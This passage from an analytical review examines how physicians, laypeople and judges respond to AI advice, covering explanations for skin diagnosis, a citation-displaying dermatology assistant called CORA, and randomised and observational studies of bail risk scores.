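One possible reason is that the text gave physicians more to disagree with. If GPT-4V mentions a scaly border that the physician can't see in the photograph, the physician may reject a correct diagnosis, whereas a prediction alone includes no such detail to dispute. Physicians' accuracy after wrong advice was no better with text than with heatmaps or similar photographs, so any such scepticism had no apparent benefit to offset the rejection of correct diagnoses.

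Written explanations seemed to improve physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. The benefit held when the AI was wrong, whereas text weakened the link for laypeople in those cases. This is the study's best sign that physicians used the text differently than laypeople did, but the group with text had only about 26 physicians, judging by the reported p-value.

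Specialists may get more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These dermatologists were judging a familiar kind of case and were usually right, while the primary care physicians were usually wrong without help. The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the improvement may not have come from catching the AI's errors.

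### The physicians had few right answers to lose

The physicians' accuracy had little room to fall after wrong advice. If their unaided accuracy was 11.5% in those cases too, abandoning every right answer would have lowered it by only 11.5 points, so it could not have fallen by 21.1 points as the laypeople's did.

In 100 cases with wrong advice, the physicians would have started with about 12 right answers and 88 wrong ones. If they kept all 12 but replaced all 88 with the AI's wrong diagnosis, their accuracy would not change, even though they had accepted wrong advice in 88% of cases. The measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues leave out those 88 cases because the physician's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. But a physician who swaps a vague wrong answer for a specific wrong one might order the wrong treatment.

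The physicians' accuracy rose so much when the AI was right that they must have taken a lot of its advice. With the prediction alone, they corrected about 37% of their wrong first choices when the AI was right and abandoned about 18% of their correct ones when it was wrong, close to the laypeople's 21%.

With written explanations, the difference between the groups looks larger, but the result is compatible with physicians being as easy to mislead as laypeople or much harder to mislead. The physicians had no net loss of right answers, while the laypeople lost about 30% of theirs. However, 26 physicians with two wrong predictions each would have had only about six right answers to lose. If each of those answers had a 30% chance of being lost, the physicians would keep all six about 12% of the time.

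The low starting accuracy is largely due to the task. Lutton (2026) reports on a *JAMA Dermatology* trial in which people identified skin conditions from photographs correctly 7.9% of the time without AI and 22.8% with it. Wrong advice could have lowered their unaided accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points, so they might also have looked resilient by Xu and colleagues' standard.

### Medical students on the physicians' task

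The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians and were scored the same way. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and that written explanations misled students more easily.

The statistical test classed participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who said they knew more about skin disease.

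This measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both cases with wrong advice wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For a layperson who also ignored the AI but was right 69.7% of the time, the chance would be only 9%.

A small difference in skill could therefore explain the whole gap between students and physicians. If nobody followed the AI and the students were right 7.8% of the time instead of 11.5%, their deferential share would be about 85%, almost 7 points above the physicians' 78%.

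The same problem affects the preprint's finding that deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy (among laypeople, 65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less accurate people are also more likely to fail the two wrong-advice cases without influence from the AI.

The preprint shows no steady trend in resilience with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI says that resilience increased with experience. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience deferred less often than those with one to three years. Participants with 5 to 10 years and those with more than 20 differed only slightly from the one-to-three-year group, and those differences could be due to chance.

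Experience may still protect physicians from wrong explanations. A better test would use cases that physicians usually diagnose correctly without help and record how often they switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

### Seeing the AI's advice first

The order made little difference to final accuracy. Laypeople who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first (−1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0). However, the AI was wrong in only about one case in six in the lay experiment and one in five in the physician experiment, so a moderate loss of accuracy on those cases would barely affect the average.

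The deferential share is more useful here than in the comparison with students, because random assignment should give both orders people of similar skill.

| Display | Increase in lay deferential share with AI first | Increase in physicians' deferential share with AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 9.7 | −0.2 |
| Heatmap | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Similar photographs | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Written explanation | 7.4 | 12.1 |

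None of these increases was statistically significant on its own, but the four lay estimates are similar and come from different people. A rough calculation that combines them gives an increase of 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 15. For physicians, the combined increase is 8 points, and the interval runs from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of 17.

Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for having clinicians answer first. They emphasise that deference rose 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations first, but after adjustment the increase was 12.1 points and could be due to chance. The case for answering first is fairly good for laypeople and weaker for physicians, although answering first did not clearly reduce final accuracy in either group.

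### Accuracy on light and dark skin

The researchers trained their models to perform similarly on light and dark skin. For the melanoma model, this reduced the accuracy gap from 9.1 to 2.1 points. Half the photographs in each task showed dark skin.

Without AI, laypeople were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin. With AI, the gap was 1.7 points. For physicians, the gap was 4.6 points without AI and 2.9 with it. Xu and colleagues describe these as relative reductions of 46.9% and 35.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. The preprint does not report the gaps separately for each display, so any benefit can be attributed only to the AI assistance as a whole, not to a particular explanation.

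An inaccurate model could widen the gap. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues in which AI that was 84% accurate reduced the gap among primary care physicians, while AI that was 47% accurate increased it. Xu and colleagues' own model was close to 47% accurate on the four main conditions before they selected the photographs.

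## Cited sources in a dermatology assistant

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment could check GPT-4V's written reasons only against the photograph and their own knowledge. When a model cites a source, physicians can also check its reasons against a text it did not write. In the interview study *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described checking which sources a model had used and said that references gave them a sense of security.

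Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a dermatology assistant that displays the passages it cites, and tested it with 46 physicians (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, preprint, August 2026). The physicians' average accuracy rose. But when CORA gave a wrong answer and a physician thought a citation supported it, the physician usually gave up a correct answer.

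### How the assistant finds and cites passages

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation also gives it documents to read when it receives a question. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual method, in which software splits the source texts into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chunks with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the software can find the ones closest in meaning to a question.

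For the physician study, CORA's library consisted of 72 European guidelines on skin conditions and a dermatology textbook. It handled each question in five steps:

1. A language model called Qwen3 planned the search. It chose which collection to search and whether to split the question into narrower ones.
2. The software retrieved the 50 passages with embeddings closest to the query.
3. Qwen3 judged whether these passages were sufficient to answer the question. If they weren't, it stated what was missing, rewrote the query and searched again, up to three rounds in total.
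4. Another model ranked all the retrieved passages by relevance and kept the top ten.
5. Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, received the question and the ten passages. Its instructions were to answer only from the passages and to list the ones it had used.

The questions were multiple choice, and Llama-4 returned only a letter and its list of cited passages, so physicians saw no argument connecting the passages to the answer.

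The model itself lists the sources it used, and no step verifies the list. Retrieval raised Llama-4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.7) on exam questions, but by 10.9 points on questions based on case reports published after its training, so it had probably already learned most of the exam answers. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three methods, including one that writes the answer first and adds citations in a later step, so those citations aren't meant to show what the system used.

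A citation can therefore help a physician even if it doesn't reflect how the assistant reached its answer, because the physician can read the passage and decide whether it establishes the answer.

### Relevant sources and supporting sources

The search in step 2 finds passages that resemble the question. A passage about the right disease and drug will rank highly even if it lacks the fact the answer depends on.

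In an example from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The guideline sentence it quoted supports the drug, dose and purpose but does not mention 12 weeks. In an example from *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a claim lists four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, but its source covers only two. Such partial support is common. *MedCite* (2025) mentions research on medical fact-checking in which the evidence partly supported 62.4% of claims.

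CORA's sufficiency check doesn't solve this problem. *Sufficient Context* (2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer to the question. This doesn't establish that the passages support the particular answer a model gives. For example, a guideline that names drug A as the first choice for a rash is sufficient for a question about first-choice treatment, but a model could still answer drug B and cite the guideline. CORA checks sufficiency before Llama-4 answers and doesn't compare the answer with the passages afterwards, which leaves that comparison to the physician.

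*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. With invented case citations in court filings, the source does not exist. CORA largely avoids that problem because it displays text from its own library, but a real passage can still be irrelevant, outdated or about a different kind of patient.

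### Two answers to each question

The physicians came from 21 countries and all worked with skin patients. Twenty of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 exam questions, which gave 736 pairs of answers. For each question, the physician:

- chose an answer without help;
- saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it;
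- kept or changed the first answer.

At every rating, the researchers repeated the instruction to judge support separately from whether CORA was right. They highlighted on-topic sentences so that raters would not overlook them in a long passage, and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings.

With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it had agreed with the physician's right answer, so these changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

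Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48). The preprint places these rates in the "appropriate reliance" part of its chart. The physicians did not meet the stricter standard that Schemmer and colleagues used, because they did not outperform CORA alone. The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions.

Both rates depended heavily on what physicians thought of the citations:

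| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they almost always kept their own. When they saw support, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, which account for all but two of the 17 right answers lost to wrong advice.

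### Why the citations were informative on average

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. Where most of them saw support, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% where they didn't. The same pattern appears in individual decisions, which can be reconstructed from the preprint's percentages:

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
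|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 522 | 46 | 92% |
| None supports the answer | 122 | 46 | 73% |

Physicians saw support for 81% of CORA's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Perceived support was therefore evidence that CORA was right, and on average the confidence it gave was not false assurance. But it was a weak check for errors, because half of the wrong answers also seemed supported.

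Switching to a supported answer was usually sensible. In the 144 supported cases where only one of CORA and the physician was right at first, CORA was right in 121. Physicians couldn't tell which were the 23 cases where they were right instead. Their habit of switching corrected 93 wrong answers but also led them to abandon 15 right ones.

Missing support was a poor reason to reject CORA's answer. In the 75 corresponding cases without perceived support, CORA was still right in 50. Physicians mostly kept their own answers, which preserved 23 correct answers but missed 33 corrections. They would have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's answers.

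That calculation favors CORA, however, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which Qwen3 had classified the retrieved passages as sufficient, 45.5% of the full set. CORA might do worse on the rest, and a physician who always accepts its answer can't catch any of its errors.

### Whether perceived support caused the errors

According to the preprint's abstract, resistance to wrong answers "fell" from 92% to 34.8% when those answers appeared to have support. The researchers compared cases that physicians had sorted themselves, rather than assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the difference may not be an effect of the citations.

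The groups are small, with 23 and 25 decisions. Their confidence intervals (17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%) are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Still, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

Uncertainty is a more serious alternative explanation. A physician who had guessed the right answer might be half persuaded as soon as CORA suggested another one, and would then be more likely both to read an ambiguous passage as support and to switch. A colleague who was sure of the answer might read the same passage sceptically and keep their answer. Perceived support would then predict switching even if the passage influenced neither physician.

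This could have happened because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. They were told to judge support separately, which may have helped but doesn't guarantee that they did. Physicians also had only low or moderate agreement about individual passages, so there was often room for opinion.

Chanda and colleagues go too far in arguing that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. A textbook or an exam's answer key can be out of date, so the physician may have read the passage correctly even though the source or the key was wrong.

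Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show what they added to the bare answer. CORA's recommendation alone might account for some of the 17 right answers that were lost. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, included answers without citations. People trusted a chatbot's answers more when citations were present, even random ones, and less when they checked the citations. But Ding and colleagues measured stated trust, which mostly reflects impressions, and their participants were not medical experts.

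Answering every question twice might also explain part of the gain in accuracy, but probably only a small part. In all 110 corrections, the physician switched to a right answer from CORA. In 44 other decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and the physician never found the right answer on reconsidering. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those decisions probably involved harder questions and CORA's wrong advice may have led physicians away from the right option.

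The results may not carry over well to a clinic. Unlike physicians in normal practice, participants were given a short list of options and were not allowed to look things up or ask a colleague. They also had to open and rate every source before continuing. A busy physician who only notices that an answer has references would be less likely to find out that they don't support it.

### An experiment that would separate citation quality from correctness

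Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the recommendation and the citation independently. Physicians would receive right and wrong recommendations, each with a source that supports the recommendation, a source that only matches the topic, a source that contradicts the recommendation, or no source.

Comparing wrong answers with on-topic sources to wrong answers with no source would show whether apparent support makes physicians abandon right answers. Comparing on-topic sources with supportive ones would show whether physicians can tell them apart. If physicians were randomly assigned different evidence for the same question, their initial uncertainty about it would be similar across the groups.

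The combination of a wrong answer and a source that actually supports it is hard to produce, because the source must also be wrong. Researchers would need outdated guidelines or passages written for the purpose.

The experiment would also have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 65% to 50%, it would need about 170 decisions in each group where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, assuming the decisions are independent. Physicians were right at first in about half of the cases where CORA was wrong, so the experiment would need roughly 320 wrong recommendations for each kind of evidence, compared with the 92 that the 46 physicians saw in total.

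### How often medical citations support their claims

Physicians judged that 60.6% of CORA's individual citations supported the claims they were cited for. In other recent tests, which mostly relied on software to judge support, the share ranged from below 30% to almost 80%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 language models on 222 questions written from four heart and diabetes guidelines. They made the task easier by supplying the relevant sections, and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. When the quotation was accurate, it fully supported the claim in 33.8% to 79.0% of cases, depending on the model. In most of the rest, it supported the claim only partly, as with the aspirin claim.

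Many of the details missing from the quotations were in the guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Another model searched the sections that Opus had received and found enough of the missing evidence to raise that figure to 85.1%. A physician who checks only the quotation can't distinguish a detail the model invented from one it read but didn't quote.

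Finding better documents doesn't seem to be enough to make citations reliable. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tested four models on 500 biomedical questions, using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. With three or five abstracts per question, the citation supported the sentence in 27% to 41% of cases. Supplying the right documents improved the answers but did not substantially improve the citations.

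Newer models don't necessarily cite more accurately either. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o, and a similar share of them were unsupported. They also found misattributions in clinical practice guidelines, so a physician can't assume that references chosen by an expert panel are always sound.

Software that checks whether cited pages support an AI's statements may understate that support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using health questions the researchers submitted in September 2026. They checked 100 statements by hand and judged 67% supported, while their software classified 54% as supported. Across 12,175 cited statements, the software classified 47.1% as supported, which the researchers corrected to 56.7% (45.3% to 68.6%). One summary, responding to a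 parent's question about a child's bumped head, included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

Unlike Chanda and colleagues, they found no relationship between how well sources supported a summary's statements and how correct the summary was, as scored against physicians' marking criteria. Summaries without any sources scored about as well as those with them.

The two systems gave different kinds of answers, which may explain the difference. CORA picked one option, so a passage either supported it or didn't. Google's summaries averaged 283 words, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. Checking citations can't reveal an omission, because a summary can lack a warning the patient needs even when every sentence in it is well supported. CORA also drew only on guidelines and a textbook, while Google's summaries often cited commercial health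 sites.

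## Risk scores before judges: a randomised bail trial and studies of overrides

CORA's citations gave physicians a passage to read before they accepted an answer. The Public Safety Assessment gives a judge at a bail hearing three scores, a recommendation and a summary of the arrestee's record. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared hearings with and without this whole package, so it can show what happens when a judge has a risk score, but not whether the reasons behind the score help the judge reject a bad one.

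### From nine factors to a recommendation

The assessment's nine factors cover the arrestee's age, current charge and criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. Race and gender are not among them. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe how the factors lead to a recommendation. In Dane County, the process has four steps:

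1. An employee of the court clerk's office looks up the arrestee's record.
2. Each factor, or combination of factors, adds a whole number of points.
3. A fixed rule converts the points into the two six-level scores and the violent-crime flag.
4. The county's Decision Making Framework combines the scores with local policy, state law and available resources. It recommends either a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail.

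The scoring rules are public and identical in every jurisdiction that uses the assessment. Anyone with the arrestee's record could recalculate the score by hand, which nobody could do with an image classifier. A judge who did so might find that the clerk had counted someone else's conviction.

The fourth step differs between jurisdictions because it includes local views about how much risk is acceptable. A judge who overrides a recommendation of cash bail may therefore accept the risk estimate but think the county is too strict, in which case the override doesn't correct a wrong prediction.

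### What the judge received

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial assigned the assessment. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. If it was odd, the judge received no printout. (The decision-makers were court commissioners, whom the published analyses call judges.)

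In every hearing, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the arrestee's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

The criminal history on the printout counts as an explanation in the broad sense, since it lists what the scores were based on. But judges received it together with the scores or not at all. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lawyers on both sides also had the printout. A changed decision could therefore be due to the scores, the recommendation, the criminal history or a lawyer's argument based on them. To test the explanation's effect, the county would have had to give some judges the scores alone and others the scores with the criminal history.

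### Agreement with advice the judge had not seen

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The two main published analyses use interim data from its first year and include only each person's first arrest in that period, 1,891 cases in total. Because the clerk's office calculated the assessment for every case, Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare judges' decisions with the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it:

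| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended, judge required cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Signature bond recommended, judge gave signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| All decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Having the printout raised the rate at which judges matched its recommendation by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Judges who had it matched the recommendation about three times in four, but judges without it did so 70% of the time because they were responding to many of the same facts.

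Judges were about as strict overall with the printout as without it, requiring cash bail in 25.6% of cases with it and 25.2% without. The printout mostly changed who had to pay, with judges requiring cash bail more often for people the assessment rated as risky and less often for others.

Because there are only two options, whenever the judge and the recommendation disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, so seeing the printout resolved about 19% of disagreements in favour of the recommendation. Given the uncertainty in that 5.6-point drop, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%. In the CORA experiment, physicians switched to the assistant's answer in 127 of the 219 cases (58%) where only one of them was right at first. The judges were evidently much less willing to change their minds. That may have been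 sensible, since CORA was right far more often than a risk score is likely to be.

### The effect on errors

Since judges sometimes moved toward the recommendation, the next question is whether they moved toward the right decision. Thanks to the randomisation, signature bonds alone are enough to calculate the difference in error rates. With missed court dates as the outcome, the interim counts published by Imai and colleagues are:

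| | Without printout | With printout | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed a court date | 218 of 943 (23.1%) | 221 of 948 (23.3%) | +0.2 |
| Signature bond, did not miss one | 487 of 943 (51.6%) | 484 of 948 (51.1%) | −0.6 |

With the printout, signature bonds that ended well fell by 0.6 points, which represents extra needless cash bail, and missed court dates rose by 0.2 points. Together, these changes add 0.8 points of errors, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6 points fewer to 8.1 points more.

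Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this calculation and applied it to slightly updated data for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The printout did not significantly change errors for any of these outcomes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the estimates are probably not precise enough to show whether judges accepted good or bad advice. Every changed decision either corrects an error or creates one. If the printout moved 5.6% of decisions toward the recommendation and none away from it, the error rate could have fallen by as much as 5.6 percentage points, if every change was a correction, or risen by as much, if every change was a mistake. The rough interval above includes both possibilities. Adjusting for the arrestees' characteristics, as they did, should narrow the interval somewhat, but a much larger sample would distinguish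 the two more reliably.

The researchers also tested whether the printout led to better overrides. When the assessment recommends cash bail and the judge gives a signature bond instead, the court later learns whether the arrestee behaved well, and the override counts as correct if they did. Judges without the printout also make decisions that happen to contradict the recommendation, so the researchers compared the rate of correct overrides in the two groups. They found no significant difference and concluded that judges did not necessarily override the recommendations correctly.

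This comparison nearly measures whether judges caught wrong advice. But the share of wrong recommendations that judges rejected also depends on how often they needlessly followed recommendations of cash bail, which the court can't count.

### The score without the judge

The score decided no cases in the trial, but the researchers could still compare its errors with the judge's, because these can differ only where the score and the judge disagree. In cases without the printout, the score recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond 195 times, and the reverse happened 89 times.

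Suppose, for illustration, that 45 of the 195 people released on a signature bond went on to commit a crime. The judge would then have been wrong about those 45 and the score about the remaining 150, so the score would have made 105 more errors. Nobody knows how the other 89 people would have behaved on a signature bond, but the score does worse than the judge whatever they would have done. If all 89 would have behaved well, the judge was wrong about every one of them, and the score made 16 more errors than the judge overall. If all 89 would have committed a crime, it made 194 more.

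Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such ranges from the actual outcomes and used the hearings with printouts to narrow them. They found that following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions, particularly for non-white arrestees. The score and the judges generally did not differ significantly in how often they released people who then misbehaved. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while judges required it in about 25%.

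Whether the score's harsher recommendations are worse than the judge's decisions depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge did better in the analysis as long as a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a violent crime. Someone who considers the violent crime two and a half times as bad as the needless bail would still prefer the judge. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly preferable only if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that the result is ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. The county chose the framework that turns scores into recommendations, so it could make the recommendations less harsh without changing how the assessment predicts risk.

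The researchers also gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. The researchers asked it to explain each decision in detail, but they analysed only the decisions. Since Llama 3 was not part of the trial, we can't tell whether its explanations would have helped a judge notice that it was too strict.

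### Why the final results showed so little change

The later summary by Griffin and colleagues, which covers the full 30 months of the trial with a two-year follow-up, confirms that judges moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

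These changes had no detectable effect on what arrestees did. In the group with printouts, 28% committed at least one new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons. One is that the assessment may have been poor at ranking risk in Dane County, because released people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Judges could have produced part of this pattern, though, by releasing high scorers mainly when they had some other reason to think them safe. Those released would then look less risky than high scorers in general. But similar instruments are not very accurate elsewhere either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that reports AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for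 six pretrial instruments, including this one, where 0.5 is guessing.

The other reason is that bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that a stricter decision would keep only about 5% of arrestees from misbehaving, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented very little crime, and the overall crime rate would be a poor measure of whether judges had used the advice well.

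This also complicates how the interim analysis measures errors. The analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if that person would also have misbehaved after paying cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but studying that requires stronger assumptions.

Dane County expanded the assessment before the trial's results were available. From January 2020, it printed one for every eligible defendant in custody, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Judges can still ignore it (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*).

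### Overrides in Virginia and among 62 bail judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two of the most informative studies of who overrides risk scores and how well they do it. Neither study randomised whether judges received a score, so both provide weaker evidence than the Dane County trial about the effect of receiving one.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied an instrument that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders who could be diverted from prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations. The offender's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the instrument recommended, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias against another racial group may explain the longer sentences.

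The instrument's influence decreased over time, whereas complacency would have increased it, because people check a system less as they get used to it. Judges may have learned that the scores did not help them much, or they may have returned to old habits once the instrument was no longer new. They accepted less advice overall, but the decline does not show whether they rejected more good advice, more bad advice or both.

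Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations for diversion. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. To estimate reoffending, they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. That assumption fails if judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score did not include.

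This evidence doesn't clearly show that the judges' overrides were mistakes. Virginia introduced the instrument mainly to reduce imprisonment, and the overrides worked against that goal. But a judge who cared more about preventing crime might have been satisfied with the same decisions.

Because cases were randomly assigned to the 62 bail judges in their study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) could compare judges who faced similar defendants. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. To find out how, the researchers collected further details from the case files, such as aggravating circumstances, the defendant's address and the pretrial officer's recommendation.

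A model trained with these details was better at predicting the successful judges' decisions, which suggests that they used the extra information consistently. They were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The less successful judges also went beyond the score, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about misconduct.

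The study covered only 62 judges and the analysis was done after the fact, so the particular details may not generalise. Still, it helps explain why overrides can have little average effect even if some judges are very good at them. It also suggests that explanations could be useful, because a list of the factors behind a score shows the judge what the score already counts, and so what other kinds of information might justify an override. But the list wouldn't show which of the remaining details matter. For example, a judge who distrusts out-of-state addresses would see that the Public Safety Assessment leaves them out, but not whether they matter.

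### The case that judges do not over-rely on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that courts rely too heavily on risk scores. They base this on findings that errors did not change in Dane County, overrides were frequent in all three studies of judges, and the influence of Virginia's instrument declined. They argue that this should ease the fear, common among lawyers, that risk scores cause automation bias.

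Laboratory experiments support the idea that people take only limited notice of risk scores. In a 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another that year, people who received a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, which they could have matched by copying it.

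Observational studies suggest slightly larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where officials used risk assessment instruments. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak.

The review is right that judges don't seem to defer to risk scores wholesale. In Dane County, the printout resolved only about a fifth of disagreements in the score's favour, which limits how many decisions wrong advice could have spoiled. This is evidence that scores have little influence, but it doesn't show that judges can tell good scores from bad ones. A judge who ignores most advice will reject most wrong advice even without recognising that it is wrong.

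In the counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges who received the assessment agreed with it 75.5% of the time, and judges who did not receive it made decisions that matched it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also makes a small mistake here, giving 70% as the rate for judges who received the assessment. Because the two rates are so close, an agreement rate without a comparison group reveals little about whether judges followed the advice.

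Override rates have the same weakness. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of right recommendations | 5 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 20 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Overall override rate | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong final decisions | 15 | 45 |

Judge A catches two-thirds of the wrong advice, while Judge B catches a sixth of it and makes 15 more errors than someone who accepted every recommendation. A court that recorded only how often its judges departed from the score could not tell the two apart. The results from the 62 bail judges suggest that real judges differ in this way, even if less sharply.

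The null result in Dane County doesn't settle the question either. Errors would stay the same if judges ignored the advice, or if they accepted good and bad advice in equal numbers. The shift of 5.6 points shows that judges did not ignore it entirely, so some of them probably changed right decisions to wrong ones.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they note that the high-quality studies cover only a few instruments in a few places, nearly all in the United States. They call for studies of how overrides change over time. Most of the instruments are simple scoring systems, so their conclusion may not apply to a language model that writes a persuasive argument for detention. The next group of experiments, which add explanations to predictions of reoffending, is closer to that situation, but most of them did not use judges as participants.

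### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

To find out whether people catch wrong advice, researchers need to know which advice was wrong. A software fault made this possible in a study outside the courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide whether to "screen in" a case, or send a social worker to visit the family. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong.

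The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker saw. Workers were more likely to screen in a case when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was accurate, so they were not simply following the score.

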